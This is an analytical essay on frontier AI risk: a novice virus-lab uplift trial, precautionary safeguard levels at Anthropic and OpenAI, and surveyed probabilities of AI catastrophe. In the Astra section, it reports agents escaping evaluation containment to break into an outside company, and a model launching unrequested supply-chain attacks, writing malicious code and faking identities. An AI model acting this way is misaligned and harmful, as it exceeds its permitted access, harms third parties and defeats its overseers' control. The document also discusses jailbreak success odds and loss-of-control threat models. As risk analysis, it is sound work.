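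Their five tasks followed the method for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They measured small volumes of liquid, grew human cells, assembled pieces of DNA, produced a virus not known to cause disease, and measured RNA. The middle three tasks formed the core sequence of steps.

Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each one came from.

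Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of one person is no evidence that AI lowered the chance of success. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by about 2.6.

The other results lean towards a small benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was larger and statistically significant. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on this task. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group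 than of the internet group had completed the step.

The researchers then combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5%. They ran this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

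For the core sequence alone, the same statistical model gave a ratio of 1.32, with an upper end of 2.35. Multiplying the internet group's 6.6% success rate by 2.35 gives about 15.5%, or roughly one novice in six. So the data do not exclude a substantial effect, even for the AI models in the trial.

The trial's designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the low success rates that occurred, the trial was too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of success, with only a 36% chance of doing so.

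Participants' records suggest why AI helped so little. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, above any single AI model, perhaps because video better shows how healthy cells look or how to keep a sample sterile. Forty percent of the people with AI never uploaded a photograph for the models to examine. Heavy users did no better than light users, so low use alone does not explain the shortfall.

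### Why the trial does not bound later models

The interval from 0.74 to 2.62 allows for chance differences between participants and between tasks, but not for a different set of models. GPT-5 became available to participants on the 28th day of the trial and Claude Opus 4.1 on the 35th, so most of the work relied on older models. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, developers had replaced nearly all of them. No published laboratory trial appears to have tested novices using 2026 models.

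This is a serious limitation because AI is changing quickly. By METR's usual scoring, the time horizon rose about fourfold between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, although the wide intervals make the size of the rise uncertain. Software tasks are a poor guide to laboratory work, so the rise doesn't show that novices would now do four times better, but it does show why an interval from 2025 can't serve as an upper bound in 2026.

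The users may also have changed. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and people who have used it longer might get more out of it. Developers have also begun to build tools that connect models to biological software and databases. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

The polyoma experiments gave a more useful upper bound than the trial by Hong and colleagues because they were designed to test a worst case. Hong and colleagues chose the best models of the day but tested them with ordinary novices rather than the most determined and skilful users they could find. In other respects the trial was easier than reality, because participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project.

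### Safeguards before proof

Some models clearly have an ability and others clearly lack it, but for models in between, tests don't settle the question. In a practice called precautionary classification, some developers now apply stronger safeguards to these models, as if they had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic wrote the principle into its policy, whose AI Safety Levels resemble Asilomar's levels of containment. Under the policy, a model needs the higher level if it reaches the threshold, or if the company has "not yet determined" that it is sufficiently far below. The developer therefore has to show that the model is safe enough for the lower level.

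Anthropic first used its third level of protection in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed it. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on the key tests, and Anthropic wrote that it "could not rule out the need" for the stronger protections. These included filters to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 measures against theft of the model. One measure limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so a thief would take a long time to copy such a large file and be more likely to get caught.

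OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025, while Hong's participants were still in the laboratory. It treated the agent as High in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI did this even though its test results were mixed and it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could give such help.

| Test | ChatGPT agent's result |
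|---|---|
| 350 questions on solving problems in virology experiments | Above the average human score of 40%, but no better than earlier models |
| 108 questions on correcting errors in laboratory protocols | Best of the OpenAI models, but below the median expert score of 42% |
| Questions on practical know-how that is rarely written down | Better than 80% of experts with doctorates, but below the experts' combined answers |
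| Ten very hard questions that require searching the literature | Four correct, against an average of 1.5 for o3 |

Seven outside experts also spent three to five hours each with a version of the agent that did not refuse requests. They thought inexperienced users would still need laboratory skills and judgement, and that the agent's mistakes could set someone with a little experience back by months.

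OpenAI reasoned that each new model had improved only slightly on the one before, but the improvements added up, and earlier models had already been close to the threshold. If it had waited for a single large jump, it might have crossed the threshold without noticing. The safety researcher Keren Gu described the safeguards, which included refusing suspicious requests and sending potentially unsafe ones to experts for review (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI later gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same classification, again without definitive evidence.

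The trial by Hong and colleagues doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong. They didn't list ChatGPT agent among their models, and their result doesn't rule out a moderate benefit from the models they did list. Precaution also makes sense because a missing safeguard could contribute to an epidemic, which is far worse than annoying some biologists with an unnecessary one.

"Cannot rule out" is as vague here as it was in the warning about mirror bacteria. It is enough to justify adding safeguards, but not to decide whether they are strong enough. That depends on how likely the harm is and what likelihood is acceptable, and OpenAI gave no number for either.

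### From doubt to proof in 25 days

OpenAI's classification of GPT-6 Astra quickly went from precautionary to firm. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only the goal.

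OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model's reasoning for risky actions, including during training.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws, but it might have seen the answers in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and, during the test, found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. These results are hard to dismiss because Astra can't have memorised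 flaws that were still unknown.

Less than 14 months earlier, ChatGPT agent had failed every unaided attempt on the network of a small online shop.

Astra also needed safeguards against its own unauthorised actions. This need became urgent in July 2026, when AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation escaped the containment that developers had assumed and broke into an outside company's systems. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it strengthened isolation and monitoring. Anthropic reported increased uncertainty in its own risk assessment after disclosures about how models had behaved in such evaluations.

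OpenAI then built a test from the hardest tasks in that evaluation, with decoy targets that a model could attack instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of runs. If there were 100 runs, the rule of three would allow a rate of up to 3%, which could mean many incidents for a model that performs millions of tasks. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in Astra's system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

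The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a pre-release version of Astra without OpenAI's cybersecurity filters. The Next Web reported that in 29.2% of simulated runs the model carried out a supply-chain attack, which plants harmful code in software that other people rely on, though nobody had asked it to. According to Forkast, Astra wrote malicious code and created fake identities. Its result of zero in OpenAI's decoy test was therefore a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

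OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra lacked dangerous abilities, so it had to argue that its safeguards would hold. In one set of tests using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each jailbreak succeeds or fails independently, an attacker with five of them would have about a 36% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once (1 − 0.915⁵ ≈ 0.36). OpenAI adds further barriers, including automated filters, and restricts the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. It judged that these measures together "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but did not say how low the risk had to be. It announced the release two days later in its *Safety overview* (2026).

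### Anthropic's chemical and biological levels

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. *CB Threat Models* summarizes CB-1 as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons. In 2026 Anthropic treated successive models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, as having reached CB-1, but none as having reached CB-2.

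In June 2026, Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 fell short of the CB-2 threshold, but called the decision much less clear than for earlier models. The company thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The definition of CB-2 had changed shortly before. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that it had referred to helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new wording requires that a model be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the new threshold looks harder to meet, because a model could speed up a team's work greatly without replacing its best specialist.

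In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gave similar grounds for ruling out CB-2. The model still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in an earlier model, and these limited its ability to substitute for scarce experts. Anthropic nevertheless released it with the expanded biological safeguards it had introduced for Fable 5.

Such judgements rest on evidence like a November exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, in which expert teams had 16 hours to work on a scientific problem with the model's help. One of the two problems involved viruses that infect bacteria. Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Thirteen of the 16 participants working on the viruses said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with an estimate of 8.4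 days in the exercise with Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored more than three out of ten for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how new an idea was or which technical details mattered.

Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what score would have changed the decision. His complaint is fair, because a threshold can't be a limit fixed in advance if nobody knows which result would cross it. Since February 2026, Anthropic has put less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall risk assessments, according to *Section 2*, a summary of one of its system cards. This suits evidence that builds up gradually, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell when the company has changed its standard.

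The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has become just as hard to rule out. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it wrote that ruling out this threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. One sign Anthropic looks for is a sustained doubling in the pace of its own development because of AI. In September it reported no such doubling.

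In November, METR estimated that AI was making research at Anthropic about 1.9 times faster, and possibly up to three times. The estimate was for a newer internal model than Mythos 5.2, but Mowshowitz considered the two reasonably close in ability. Anthropic still judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold of two, and Mowshowitz argued that the company could not be confident of this.

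## Probabilities stated for an AI catastrophe

OpenAI and Anthropic classified their models without stating a probability of catastrophe. Many other people have stated one, most often 10%, though they rarely use that figure for the same event.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The same month, the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* quoted Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. The article's summary shortened his deadline to "this decade".

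Both figures are probability estimates, and so are nearly all the others in circulation.

### Surveys of researchers

The most quoted 10% figure comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. For its fourth survey, in December 2024, it emailed 19,874 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports that 2,052 replied and that 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

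One question, which set no deadline, was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers; about a quarter of respondents answered 25% or more.

A year earlier, the median answer to the same question had been 5%. The doubling may reflect greater worry, but the median can shift abruptly because people answer in round numbers. In 2024, 51% gave at least 10%, so a slightly different sample could have produced a lower median. The wording of the question matters about as much. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reported on the 2023 survey, which used several versions of the question. The share of respondents giving at least 10% ranged from 37.8% to 51.4% across versions.

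Another pair of questions shows how strongly wording affects the answers. In 2024, researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, and even odds that every occupation could be automated by 2098. The two events sound nearly identical, and the survey team could not fully explain the 56-year gap.

Only about one in ten of those invited replied, and critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to respond. The true share who would answer 10% or more could be anywhere from about 5%, if none of the others would, to about 95%, if all of them would. It is probably much nearer the middle, but the survey can't show where. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings had led people to underrate the method.

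Estimates depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience of a Harvard talk answered a similar question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. People who attend a talk about AI and extinction are not a typical sample, and the wording of the two questions differed slightly.

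*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how AI models answered when researchers asked them the AI Impacts question. The models' agreement with the human median is weak support for that median, because they learned from text that people wrote, probably including coverage of the surveys. The researchers also asked for a range that the model was 90% confident contained the true value. The top of that range reflects the model's degree of belief and is not an upper bound on the risk.

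### Forecasting panels and models

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and members of the public. In May and June 2026, they estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Each considered a world where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and one where it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical work.

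| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These estimates are conditional, so working out an overall risk from the table also requires judging how likely rapid progress is. The 10% at the bottom right is the probability of an outcome less extreme than extinction.

A third method is to estimate the probability of each step toward a catastrophe and multiply the results, as biologists did for escaped bacteria. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates did this for the risk from an out-of-control general AI, but allowed for large uncertainty about each step. His best estimate was about 1.6%, and he thought the true risk was more likely than not below 3%.

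A made-up example shows why the uncertainty changes the answer. Suppose that a disaster requires three steps, and that each is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. Using the average for each step gives

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

In half of the eight possible combinations, at least two steps are unlikely and the risk is below 1%. In one of the eight, all three steps are likely and the risk is 73%. So someone can believe the danger is probably tiny even though their average risk across all eight combinations is 12.5%.

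Bates considers averages misleading for this reason. An average is still the right figure for expected loss, because the one bad combination accounts for nearly three quarters of the expected harm. He also thought the risk could well be higher than his 3%.

Max Tegmark and three of his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed that companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. Tegmark estimated it at 90%, according to a press report quoted in Mano Singham's *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI*.

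The name invites confusion, because Compton's three in a million was an acceptable limit and the constant named after him is an estimate.

### The objection that the numbers have no basis

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argued that governments should ignore all stated probabilities of an AI catastrophe. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that each fails for AI.

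One way to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe is to count past events in a group of similar cases, called a reference class. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

One way to estimate the probability of an unprecedented event is to calculate it from a theory. Astronomers have never recorded an asteroid impact that threatened humanity, but they have seen thousands of small ones and know how frequency falls as size increases. They can extrapolate to the large ones and estimate how much dust would ruin harvests worldwide. There is no comparable theory of AI development, which depends on inventions and on how governments respond.

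Probabilities stated for an AI catastrophe rest on judgement, which people usually trust when the forecaster has a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor examined a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute had AI experts and superforecasters debate AI risks for months. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave answers close to zero. Few participants changed their minds, even though the organisers paid them for persuading others.

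A good forecasting record would not settle who was right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same probabilities but never goes below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and then only slightly. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher.

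That number is so large partly because the two forecasters in the calculation predict different events, so luck affects their scores separately. If both predicted the same events, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough. Nobody makes that many forecasts either, so the objection still holds.

They also suspect the estimates are too high, because people who think AI could change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The Harvard audience shows how strong this selection effect can be. But the superforecasters, who should have been subject to the same effect, gave much lower numbers than the AI experts.

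### Replies to the objection

The podcast Doom Debates, in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), called Narayanan and Kapoor's essay a simple misunderstanding of Bayesian probability, in which a degree of belief needs no reference class. That is true of Bayesian probability, but it doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept that a unique event can have a probability. They argue that a government has to justify costly restrictions to people who disagree, and that a forecaster's hunch is a poor justification.

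Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a better reply in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. She argued that stating beliefs as probabilities makes people accountable, because others can check who has been right about AI progress, and that probabilities can be used alongside scenarios and verbal descriptions. Terms like "likely" and "cannot rule out" are no better grounded than 10%, and they make it harder to tell when someone was wrong.

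The most serious difficulty is that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can say that it is low. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. That is a reasonable principle for laws that limit freedom, but it is also a choice about who bears the risk of a mistake. They also wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which nobody can judge without at least a rough idea of the probabilities.

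They wanted governments to act, and favoured policies that would help whether the risk was high or negligible. Governments do not need a probability estimate as long as such policies are enough.

Later writers have made similar objections to the numbers. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal pointed out that extrapolating the trend in deaths caused by AI would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but only for current AI, not the future systems that worry people. Hinton said of his own 10% estimate that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

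### How forecasters did on nearer questions

Narayanan and Kapoor thought that forecasting milestones, such as test scores, was more worthwhile because the forecasts can be checked soon. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had been settled by mid-2025. Overall, superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well, so these results do not show whether 3% or 0.38% deserves more trust.

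The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. Language models scored much higher than forecasters expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The Institute's later *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded from recent test scores that the median expert on its panel was also substantially underestimating progress.

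The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both groups on the panel raised their expectations of AI's impact in the nine months to spring 2026. In 2016, the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave even odds of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2061, 45 years away. By the end of 2024, their date for even odds was 18 years away.

This record is evidence about only one part of the risk estimate, the speed of AI progress. If experts tend to underestimate that speed, the rapid scenario is likelier than they think. The panel judged a catastrophe by 2050 or 2100 to be about five times more likely in that scenario than in the slow one, so its overall risk estimates would be too low. The 38 short-term questions do not test the other part, the chance that a very capable AI causes a catastrophe, and an expert's accuracy on test scores may not carry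 over to it.

The panel gave one forecast of harm that could be checked fairly soon. The median expert saw a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause a single event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster put the chance at 70% and the public at 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happens by 2050, is as likely as not to happen by 2035.

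### Trinity as an example for AI

People on opposite sides of the AI debate cite the Trinity test. Tegmark sees it as an example of responsible behaviour because the physicists calculated the danger before going ahead, which AI companies have not done. The newspaper report that Singham quotes misstates Compton's figure as one in three million, as Horgan did, but Singham points out that Tegmark's paper gives it correctly.

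In August 2026, Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a comment on a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" that the Manhattan Project had thought it might ignite the oxygen in the atmosphere and had gone ahead anyway. He feared that competition with China would push AI developers into similar risks. A critic replied that this account was wrong because the physicists had ruled out the danger by calculation before the test.

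The critic's account is closer to the historical record, since Bethe had ruled out ignition in 1942 and the gas in question was nitrogen. But Teller's letter to Fermi suggests that this conclusion was less certain at the time of the test than it became later. Zhao's argument doesn't depend on the history, since a race could make people take excessive risks whether or not the physicists did.

A reader of Singham's blog raised a different problem with Tegmark's comparison, remarking that physicists at least knew enough to do a calculation about fusion and asking what a calculation about AI would be based on.

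| | Ignition of the atmosphere | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Nitrogen nuclei fuse and heat the surrounding air | Many suggested, including misuse, a reckless race and loss of control |
| Measured quantities | Nuclear masses, energy released, and the rate at which hot gas radiates | Test scores, length of tasks completed, and incidents so far |
| Main unknown | How readily nitrogen nuclei react | What future systems will be able to do, and what they will do with it |
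| Condition for safety | Energy lost exceeds energy produced | None that anyone can calculate |
| Evidence from nature | Stars, which burn nitrogen slowly | None |

The fourth row matters most. The physicists could assume a worst-case value for the unknown reaction rate and still find that the air cooled. For AI, the corresponding worst-case assumption is that a future system can do anything and will use its abilities against people. That assumption makes catastrophe certain, so it gives no useful upper bound.

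Physicists who checked the ignition argument reached the same conclusion, but AI specialists disagree almost completely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from under 0.01%, by Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by Roman Yampolskiy, both computer scientists. It warns that some estimates refer to extinction and others to permanent loss of power, but these definitions are unlikely to explain a 10,000-fold range.

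Forecasts can also change the risk from AI, whereas they could not change how nitrogen behaves. If enough people believe that AI is dangerous, they may slow its development or make it safer, which would lower the risk. A stated probability therefore means little unless it specifies how people are assumed to respond, and most surveys don't specify this.

### Numerical limits for AI

Using any of these estimates to make a decision requires a limit to compare it with. In a comment on a newsletter by the AI critic Gary Marcus, a researcher who works on a step-by-step model of AI risk proposed settling the decision thresholds first. He wrote that people care about the probability mainly because a higher one makes them willing to give up more to reduce it. Tegmark hoped that a figure calculated by several companies would create the political will for global safety rules, but such a figure would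 not determine what probability is too high.

No leading developer or regulator appears to have adopted a maximum probability for an AI catastrophe. Developers use capability thresholds, and governments have acted without numerical limits. In June 2026 the US government used an export-control directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

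Limits from the earlier cases would be very hard to apply. The median of 10% in the AI Impacts survey is about 33,000 times Compton's three in a million. Even the panel's lowest figure, 0.08% by 2030 under slow progress, implies a large expected loss. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of eight billion people means 800 million deaths, so

0.0008 × 800 million = 640,000 expected deaths

at least, against the 1,000 that Ord and colleagues used as an example of what people might accept from a collider. Anyone who adopted such a limit and believed the panel would have to stop AI development. To continue, they would have to reject the estimates, or accept a much looser limit and argue that the benefits justify it.

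Without an agreed limit, people can read the same number in opposite ways. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor said that was about a thousand times too high to count as optimistic.

In 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers what speed of AI development would make them most optimistic, and 34% chose faster, 29% chose the current pace and 34% chose slower. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a different survey, in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.
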